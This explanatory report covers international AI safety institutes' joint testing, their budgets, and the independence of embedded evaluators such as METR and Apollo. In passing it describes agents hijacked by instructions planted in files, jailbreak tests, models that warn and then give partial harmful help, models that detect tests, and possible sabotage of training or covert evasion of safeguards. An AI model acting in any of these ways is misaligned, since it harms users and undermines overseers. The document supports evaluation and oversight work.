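The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test in October and November 2024. Each ran the same public tests on the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and they compared the results. Two of the tests were too easy to show differences between the best models of the time, but this hardly mattered, because the purpose was to find out why testers' results differ.

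Singapore, Britain and the United States tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while Britain got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the teams found the cause by sharing their code and records and reading the model's answers together. The differences came from the software that extracted the final answer and from limits on how much text the model could write. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% with no change to the model.

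The second disagreement came from how the teams prompted the model, not from a bug. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the score combines precision (how many of the model's answers are right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gives). The US team got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The US team asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions. Singapore gave the model four worked examples, and Britain gave it none. The US figure is a better guide to what the model can do with help, while the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get.

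Only the US team ran the third test, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the test itself may have caused some of the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, which a network of ten can arrange more easily than one institute.

### Do safeguards work in other languages?

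Singapore led a larger exercise with the network's members other than the United States, and the first results came out in February 2025. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts that covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. For each language, people then judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful to somebody doing harm.

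*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average across the languages, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

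On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. A government therefore can't estimate a model's safety in its own language by subtracting a fixed amount from the English score. The two models also differed from each other, by up to 31 points in a single category in Kiswahili.

Some failures were easy to miss because a model would warn that a request was illegal or dangerous and then give part of the help anyway. The testers' AI grader often accepted such answers because of the warning. It disagreed with human graders in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones. An institute that relied only on automatic grading could have reported safeguards that weren't there.

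A translated prompt can also fail to fit local law. Canada's team prepared prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada. One prompt, meant to test misuse, treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but the request was legal in Canada because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to local law and culture instead of translating them word for word. This makes a test fairer to each country but makes exact comparisons between languages harder.

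The figures are only indicative. They come from a single run per language, with repeat runs in a few languages as a check, and most languages had few human graders.

### When models act as agents

In the third exercise, with results released in July 2025, the same nine members tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One part, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless but included a hijacking attempt, for instance in a file the agent had to read. A third kind was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

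The larger, closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed about 23%. Seah and colleagues note that even the best results for a language were lower than those for the weakest category in the previous, conversational exercise. This suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, but the difference is smaller than the percentages imply. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused to do it or couldn't use its tools properly, and about 30% of innocent tasks in English ended in such execution failures. An agent that used its tools badly could therefore get a low safety score without leaking anything.

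The ranking of languages is also uncertain. Each model had 156 tasks in each language, so a pass rate of 46% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The closed model's results ranged from about 33% to 57%, more than chance would normally produce, but its safeguards are not the only possible explanation. Some translated tools stopped working because a name was changed in the task but not in the tool. Graders also disagreed about what counted as harm, for example whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. English did slightly better overall, but Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across risks and models.

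AI graders did worse when judging agents than when judging conversations. One disagreed with people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. They sometimes passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which people counted as a failure. France's team also found a flaw in the grading instructions, which had the AI grader identify the type of task even though the testers already knew it. The team replaced that question with one about whether the tools had failed, which helps to separate an unsafe agent from an incompetent one.

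Britain led the other part, on cybersecurity. British, Australian and European Union testers ran two open models on the 40 Cybench challenges and on 79 easier ones from another benchmark, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Changing the instructions or removing individual tools made no significant difference, and raising the temperature worsened only one model's results.

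That model used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the budget hardly helped because the model was repeating unproductive approaches. In AISI's later tests of stronger models, larger budgets helped considerably, so institutes have to recheck the effect of token limits as models improve.

South Korea and Singapore followed this exercise with their own test of whether agents could do ordinary customer service and office work without leaking data, according to Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The subject came from the earlier exercise, in which agents had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. With only two countries involved, the teams could concentrate on making the tasks and tools more realistic, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage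 risks in realistic tasks*.

### A new name and narrower guidance

The network's founding statement in 2024 called it a new phase of cooperation "on AI safety". In San Diego in December 2025, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflected the network's evolving priorities and would help its science keep pace with AI. British ministers also linked better measurement to public trust and wider use of AI.

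The new name describes the network's joint tests quite well, since they had always been about measurement. It also suited a group whose British and American members no longer called themselves safety institutes. But the name leaves out what the measurements are for, and a network devoted to measurement has less reason than one devoted to safety to ask what governments should do about a dangerous result.

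In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement. They said evaluators should have a clear purpose, describe their methods, check the quality of their results, state how uncertain they are and consider different languages and cultures. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists open questions. Members and companies hadn't agreed on whether every test needs a theory of how harm would occur, or on what testers should publish when openness could help someone copy a dangerous ability.

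The first full guidance followed at a meeting in Seoul in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It advises them to grade every model in the same way but to adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know its best performance, and to compare automatic grades with human judgement on a representative sample. The joint tests had already shown the reasons for this advice.

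The document leaves out safeguard testing, agents, expert assessments, uplift studies, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which the network had named as a priority in 2024. Starting with the simplest kind of test makes sense for new evaluators, and members plan to work on agents next. But more than 18 months after the launch, the guidance didn't yet cover the tests that matter most for deciding whether a frontier model is dangerous.

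### Methods without access

AISI can't share an unreleased American model with testers in Kenya or Japan, because developers give access to particular institutes on confidential terms. The joint tests therefore used mostly open-weight models. Membership of the network doesn't give a country early access to new frontier models, and the country would receive a warning about one only if the developer or another government chose to pass it on.

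Shared methods are still useful. Singapore's first GSM8K score would have been wrong if the country had worked alone, and no single institute had the speakers to grade answers in Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. A small institute can also start with Inspect or Moonshot instead of writing its own software. Once it has a sound method, it can test any open-weight model without needing permission. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in cyber ability, so a country with good testers has only a short wait to learn what such systems do.

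The delay is most serious for closed models. Testers in another country can test a released model through its public service, but they can't switch off its filters or check what a developer told AISI. They also can't repeat AISI's private tests, so they have to trust the British result or do without it.

Members could share more than they do now. AISI might tell other governments that a model had passed a certain level of ability, how it had tested this and how sure it was, without sharing the model or the dangerous test questions. The Canadian paper's argument for openness with selected omissions lends some support to this approach. Such a warning would still depend on the developer's agreement with AISI, so the best time to settle the terms for sharing is when an institute negotiates access, before it has found anything alarming.

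### What is the American role now?

The United States founded the network and was its first chair, but by December 2025 it had handed coordination to Britain. American testers didn't take part in the second or third joint exercises, though the United States remained a member. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among the attendees at the July 2025 meeting, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. The cyber part of the third exercise also used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written.

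The United States still takes part in the network, but its stated aims have changed. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for American interests there. When the network launched in 2024, NIST emphasised a common scientific basis for safety and offered $3.8 million through the aid agency USAID, partly for research on synthetic content. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

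The United States now exerts most of its influence through its technical documents. The network's July 2026 guidance builds on CAISI's draft practices for automated benchmarks and repeatedly refers readers to them for more detail. This serves Lutnick's aim of American leadership in AI standards, but the other members also benefit, because advice to inspect test questions or report uncertainty is equally useful for testing American and Chinese models. Each country still decides which models to test and which results to publish.

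## How much money and staff do the institutes have?

Britain's AISI has a planned budget of £60 million for the financial year 2026/27 and about 100 staff. The US centre gets $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI a further £120 million but did not say how many years this would cover.

The official British figures are in DSIT (2025), which gives planned research budgets up to 2029/30 for the science department to which AISI belonged, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which gives the extra money. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a staff number for AISI and the same American budget figure as the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

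| Body | Kind of figure | Amount | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Annual budget, planned | £66m | 2025/26 | DSIT |
| AISI | Annual budget, planned | £60m a year (£240m in all) | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | DSIT |
| AISI | Extra pledge | £120m | Announced October 2026, no period given | HM Treasury |
| AISI | Staff | About 100 | May 2026 | The New York Times |
| US centre | Annual budget | $10m | November 2026 | ABC News |
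| AI Biosecurity Lab (separate from AISI) | Government pledge | £100m | Announced October 2026, no period given | HM Treasury |
| AI Biosecurity Lab (separate from AISI) | Support in kind from companies | Up to £200m | Announced October 2026, no period given | HM Treasury |

AISI had more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026, so its total, including policy and office staff, is probably somewhat higher.

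The New York Times also reports that £360 million of government money backs AISI. That must cover several years, since the department's plans for the five years from 2025/26 total only £306 million. The newspaper published its figure five months before the government announced the new £120 million, so it seems to be a coincidence that the figure equals that money plus the planned £240 million.

### Comparing the two budgets

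The Associated Press's "one-eighth" fits the British plan as it stood before the October 2026 pledge. Late that month, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million into $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, AISI's £60 million is worth $80.5 million, eight times the American budget.

AISI's budget comes to about £600,000 ($805,000) per employee. Staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, less than a quarter of that amount, before pensions and other employment costs. The rest can pay for things like computing, outside experts and grants, though partners may fund some of the grants.

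Neither the Associated Press nor The New York Times gives a staff number for the US centre, so its spending per employee can't be compared with AISI's. At AISI's cost per head, $10 million would support about 12 people. If the centre spent all of that on staff, at an assumed $250,000 each, it could employ 40 but would have nothing left for computing.

The $10 million also understates what the United States spends on testing AI. Other budgets pay for the National Security Agency's classified tests and for the officials from other agencies who join the centre's evaluations. Britain's figure understates its spending too, though to a lesser degree, because AISI gets help from the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence laboratory.

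In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million of support in kind. The full amount would be more than three years of AISI's planned budget and about 27 years of the US centre's, but it is a small part of what the two companies spend.

Such ratios mean that the companies can easily outbid the institutes for people and computing, but the ratios don't measure how much good testing costs. An institute doesn't have to train a frontier model or serve it to millions of users, and CAISI completed its 40-odd evaluations on a small budget. More money also wouldn't get testers earlier access to a model.

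### The extra £120 million

John Healey, the Chancellor, presented the money as part of an AI package in the Budget of 28 October 2026. Two days earlier, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) put the total at more than £600 million. By Budget day it was more than £700 million, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). HM Treasury said AISI's share was for testing new systems, doing research and developing technical standards.

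The Treasury's entry for AISI doesn't state a period, although its package does so for some other items. The AI Economics Institute, for example, gets £23 million over three years, Stan reports. The period makes a large difference to AISI's annual budget:

| If the £120m lasts | Extra per year | AISI's annual budget | Compared with the US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | £60m | £120m | 16 times |
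| Three years | £40m | £100m | 13 times |
| Four years | £30m | £90m | 12 times |

These figures assume that the government spreads the money evenly and keeps the planned £60 million a year. Even the slowest spending schedule would raise AISI's annual budget by half.

The same package pays for other bodies that will need similar specialists. A £40 million National Agentic Security Unit is to detect and respond to AI systems acting outside their intended controls. A £70 million centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and a £60 million National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend against attacks. These bodies could make AISI's warnings more useful by acting on them, but they may also compete with AISI to hire the few people who understand both AI and cybersecurity.

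### How a promise becomes money

In Britain, the Treasury sets limits on each department's spending for several years at a time. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set limits for day-to-day spending up to 2028/29 and for capital investment up to 2029/30. AISI's plan runs to the later date, presumably because British budget rules generally count research as investment. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI's £240 million was part of £2 billion that the science department received for the government's AI plan.

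The department then divides its settlement among its programmes and can later change the amounts. DSIT warned that actual spending might differ from its figures. It said it would move some money between years, take money from programmes that underspent, and reduce investments that weren't delivering what it expected. If AISI underspent because it couldn't hire fast enough, some of its £60 million could go elsewhere without any decision to cut AISI.

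Parliament also has to approve each department's spending every year, through documents called Estimates. According to a memorandum the UK Parliament published on the 2025/26 budget, the government had announced £42 million for a programme called AI Exemplars, but the department's own budget rose by £40.5 million. The difference was due to the formula that gives Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland their share. AISI's £120 million has to go through the same process before anyone can spend it.

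Ministers could still raise or lower the sums that the table shows for the last years of AISI's plan. The department that drew up the plan has since merged with another, and HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says that the next spending review will take place in 2027, which is before AISI is due to receive that money.

The US Congress normally authorises a programme and funds it in separate laws. An authorisation law sets up the programme and may state how much Congress could spend on it. An appropriations law then lets the agency spend a particular amount, usually for one year. Different committees write the two laws, and the authorised sum is only a recommendation to the appropriations committees. If Congress authorised $50 million for the US centre but appropriated $10 million, the centre would have $10 million.

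The US centre, by contrast, receives money every year although it has no statute of its own. Jay Obernolte's bill would give it one, but the House science committee left the amount of funding and a possible cap on the number of technical experts undecided. A low cap could limit the centre's work even if Congress later gave it much more money.

By August 2026, OpenAI was asking policymakers for more money for the centre, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI might want this because a well-staffed centre could test its models quickly and find flaws it had missed, whereas an understaffed one might delay a launch. It might also hope that a strong federal tester would persuade states not to write their own rules. Congress would have to vote for any increase.

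### Cuts, freezes and departures

Under AISI's original plan, its budget was to fall 9%, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2026/27, and then stay at that level. DSIT said the money would maintain current operations. But with inflation at 2%, the £60 million due in 2029/30 would be worth £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices. DSIT's total research budget was meanwhile to grow faster than inflation, and its spending on the National Measurement System, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, was to rise from £130 million to £145 million.

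Ministers were therefore planning to spend slightly less on testing AI while AISI was finding that models were improving quickly. The October 2026 pledge should more than reverse the planned cut, unless the government spreads the money over a very long period.

The American centre's budget looks flat. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the centre would receive about $10 million that year, and the Associated Press gave the same annual figure in November. Its troubles in 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned staffing. It was threatened with mass firings in early 2025 but escaped them. The Associated Press says the centre has since "experienced departures" but doesn't say how many. It also lost two directors between April and July 2026.

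Departures can hurt an institute even if its budget stays the same. Suppose four people know how to build and run an institute's cyber tests and three of them leave. The institute can still pay replacements, but recruiting them may take months, and new staff need time to learn the tests and win developers' trust, so the loss would be harder to reverse than a cut to the computing budget.

### Pay and recruitment

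AISI pays salaries of up to £145,000 (about $195,000), which is low for AI researchers. According to The New York Times, many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies to do a government "tour of duty". AISI's budget is too small to match such offers widely, since paying forty researchers $2 million a year each would use up the whole £60 million.

It could still narrow the gap. Raising 50 people's pay by £50,000 each would cost £2.5 million a year, about 4% of the budget before the October pledge, plus employment costs. That wouldn't match a company's offer, but it might keep an experienced tester for another year or two. Limits on public sector pay, and the resentment that large exceptions could cause, may be bigger obstacles than the money.

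Government jobs also offer things a company can't, including access to classified information and several competitors' models, and influence over policy. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco.

Avoiding conflicts of interest can cost recruits more than the lower salary. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a decision he called "expensive". The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times. An early shareholder's gain would be smaller than that 225-fold rise, because companies issue new shares as they raise money. Requiring staff to sell such shares protects an institute's independence but will put off some of the people with the most relevant experience.

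### Computing and company credits

Larger token budgets make testing more expensive. AISI has raised the limit for each attempt at its hardest cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. In a test with 40 tasks and ten attempts at each, that change would raise the total from 1 billion tokens to 20 billion if every attempt reached the limit. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the cost of testing one model would rise from $5,000 to $100,000.

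AISI could afford a $100,000 test many times a year. For the US centre, one such test would take 1% of its annual budget, and five tests on each of ten models would take half. A developer may waive the charge for tests of its own unreleased model, but then the institute depends on the company for computing as well as access. To run an open-weight model itself, an institute has to own or rent the machines instead.

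Britain also provides computing through the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for AI research. The science department's settlement included money to expand the supercomputers' capacity twentyfold, and Civil Service World lists that money separately from AISI's £240 million. Time on these machines could be worth a lot to AISI without appearing in its budget.

The AI Biosecurity Lab will get much of its computing from companies. It is an independent non-profit, separate from AISI, that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. According to the Cabinet Office, cited in Ingham (2026), *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide computing, model credits (prepaid use of a company's models) and technical help. But HM Treasury describes the whole £200 million as credits.

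If the companies provide the full amount, their support will nominally be worth twice the government's £100 million. But the lab can't pay a biologist or buy a sequencing machine with credits, and it can probably use them only on the models of the company that issued them. The credits may also cost the companies less than their face value, since companies normally charge more for the use of a model than they spend running it. The offer is still valuable to a lab that plans to use a lot of AI, but it makes the lab partly dependent on two of the companies whose models AISI tests.

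## What has happened to independent evaluation?

An evaluation is independent if no one with an interest in the result, including the model's developer, controls its scope, findings or publication. Governments can have such an interest, for instance when they promote their own AI industries, so public funding alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. By this definition, none of the main evaluators of frontier models is fully independent. AISI and the US centre depend on developers for access, and on politicians for their funding, their leaders and their freedom to publish. Private evaluators have taken on more of the work since 2025, but they can see only what developers agree to show them.

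### Five tests of independence

It helps to split the definition into five questions:

- **Who grants access?** A developer that can refuse access can punish a harsh report by refusing it next time.
- **Who sets the scope?** An evaluator can answer a narrow question honestly and still miss the danger.
- **Who pays?** An evaluator that needs a developer's next contract has a reason to be lenient.
- **Who can stop publication?** People outside can't act on a finding they never see.
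- **Who can dismiss the evaluator?** For a private evaluator, losing access amounts to dismissal.

The best-known private evaluator is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that began as ARC Evals. METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies give it access and tokens for its research.

| | AISI | US centre | EU AI Office | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers grant it, because no law obliges them to | Developers grant it, for the same reason | The law grants it, mostly once a model is on sale in Europe | Developers grant it and can refuse requests |
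| Scope | AISI's staff, within a remit that ministers can change | Staff choose the tests, but the Commerce Department and White House set the tasks | The AI Act, which limits evaluations to compliance and systemic risk | The evaluator and the developer negotiate it |
| Money | British taxpayers | American taxpayers | European taxpayers | Varies; some refuse payment, but developers often supply computing |
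| Publication | Ministers can stop it, because AISI is part of the government | Officials can stop it, and reportedly did in June 2026 | The Commission can stop it, and must protect trade secrets | Developers can often cut confidential evidence, but not conclusions |
| Dismissal | Ministers, because AISI has no statute | The administration, which fired a director in April 2026 | The Commission, which employs the staff | The developer, by ending access |

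Of these evaluators, the EU AI Office depends least on developers, because it is the only one with a legal right to access their models. It is less independent of politics, because the Commission also wants European AI companies to grow and negotiates trade with the United States, and an investigation of an American developer could affect both. The Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them. METR gives the Office technical assistance and is also a partner of AISI, but it depends on American companies for access to models. Regulators and companies evidently draw on the same small group of specialists.

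Politicians have treated AISI and the US centre very differently, although the two look alike in the table. British ministers could legally have fired AISI's director within days or paused its reports. Their restraint has been AISI's main protection so far, and the next government might not show the same restraint.

Whether a report is published matters more than whether a company paid for it. Readers who know about the payment can judge the findings with that in mind, but only if the report is published.

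### Has repositioning weakened evaluation?

The changes of name and purpose could have weakened evaluation by leading institutes to drop subjects, withhold findings, lose staff, or let trade and security aims shape their results. There is some evidence of each, mostly from the United States.

The subject most clearly dropped in Britain is bias. In the United States it is deception by American models, which Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI left out. Private evaluators have done more to fill the American gap than the British one. OpenAI's four new outside assessors will all study misaligned behaviour or how to detect it, but OpenAI has not announced an assessment of discrimination.

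AISI has published more since it was renamed than before, including its first public overview of frontier models. The US centre's reported pause in June 2026 looks like a clear loss, but the centre's main failure to inform the public is its lack of reports devoted to American models, which predates the pause.

AISI has grown, while the US centre has lost two directors and an unknown number of other staff. The centre's new mission can't fully explain these losses. The mass firings of 2025 threatened new employees across the government, and Collin Burns was reportedly removed because of the White House's dispute with Anthropic.

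**Trade and security aims.** The US centre chose to report on Chinese models, which suited American trade policy, but some of its findings were favourable to those models and there is no sign that it falsified any. In Britain, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute, presumably AISI. The likely reason is pressure from the White House, which had reportedly asked that American agencies see new models first.

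AISI got its access back after 17 days. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer from the Foreign Office on 3 December, says that AISI continues to test the most capable models before deployment. But even AISI's automated tests can take two weeks, so a 17-day delay could leave no time to test a model before its launch. The episode also suggests that a foreign government can interrupt AISI's work without any change to British law or budgets.

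### What a security remit has brought

Supporters of the new security remits expected them to bring classified expertise, money and political attention. The institutes already had some of this expertise through GCHQ in Britain and the National Security Agency in the United States. The remits made such links more regular, through AISI's work with the defence laboratory and CAISI's agreements to test in classified environments. This should improve tests for weapons risks, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret, but it also means fewer outsiders can check the work.

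The new name did not bring AISI more money at first. Its planned budget fell in 2026/27, and ministers promised extra money only in October 2026, after models had become much better at hacking and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The US centre's budget stayed flat. Japan planned to double its institute's staff and then gave it national security work without changing its name. Governments seem to have paid for testing because of what models could do, regardless of the institutes' names.

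In Britain, the best argument for the security remit is that it attracts political attention. The Prime Minister read his institute's warning aloud to senior MPs. In the United States, ABC News reports that some people hope moving the centre closer to President Trump will bring it prominence and perhaps funding. The move had brought no announced funding increase by early December.

The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. The UK's AISI then grew and published more, while the US centre lost its leaders. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the renaming mattered less than how each government treated its testers.

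### The work inside the companies

Institutes mostly test models that are nearly ready for release, or already out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for scheming against their developers, gives three reasons:

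- A company's staff may use a model internally long before release, and a misaligned one could, for example, sabotage the training of its successor.
- The risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do about a warning.
- The model may recognise a test and behave differently.

Apollo proposes embedding evaluators in the companies, with the same access as employees. It wants to do this work itself, so it stands to benefit, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute. A test of a finished model can't show what happened while the company was training it, or whether anyone was watching.

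Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included access to the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

METR has also criticised a company publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but other evidence, including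 its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it has no veto. But Anthropic can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

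According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the condition of operational independence only loosely, because its team needs Anthropic's offices, computers and permission to do the work.

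Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee. METR has similar access but less authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that has a legal right to inspect the bank and can order changes. METR has neither power, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, has only authority that Anthropic can take away, and is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR.

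METR's published criticism is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly with AI companies, and in a field this small most competent evaluators will know people at the leading ones. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because if it wrote a harsh report on Anthropic, it couldn't stop the company from refusing the next evaluation.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

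METR published its most important assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. It was trying to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which AISI can't determine by testing a finished model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and talked to researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it had expected. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself.

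Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

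METR therefore relied partly on other evidence to choose between these possibilities, much of which readers can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, say whether they depended on redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

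METR's access did reveal something no outsider could have found. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also read, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a rate of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

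Liam Byrne, the MP who had raised the redactions with Andy Burnham, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November on behalf of the House of Commons committee he chairs. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. The reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

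The same day, Byrne (2026) asked in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that competitors shouldn't see the evidence. That doesn't really answer this request, because a committee that kept the report secret wouldn't be giving it to competitors.

In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because the science of measuring loss of control is too young for outsiders to accept a verdict on trust. Cotra also argued that published evidence lets companies copy each other's safety methods, brings in scientists who don't profit from faster development, and shows which evaluators do good work. METR itself described its methods in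 its investigation of the Hugging Face attack but did not publish its prompts or code.

Anthropic and Cotra both assume that competitors read these reports closely. Cotra wants competitors to learn how to monitor a model, and Anthropic doesn't want them to learn how to build one faster. An evaluator could often separate these two kinds of information, but this is hard with evidence about how AI speeds up research, because it may also show competitors how to speed up their own.

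### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-like access on 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November the company announced pilot agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what each will do:

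- Apollo Research will investigate whether a model could secretly act against what its developers want without OpenAI's safeguards catching it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It has also provisionally agreed to another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. It will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.
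- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

OpenAI has worked with outside testers since GPT-4. OpenAI says it previously let outside teams test early versions of its models using their own methods. The new agreements also give testers access to training records, internal tests and some staff. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months.

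The assessors can publish their own reports, subject to limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it from another source, such as records. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

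Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually open account of the pilot's terms. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace, approves the staff, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the unredacted report.

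One of its terms seriously restricts Transluce, which will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about such models. Apollo thinks some of the worst risks may begin with internal use. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users, it could tell the committee, but the public wouldn't learn about it from the report.

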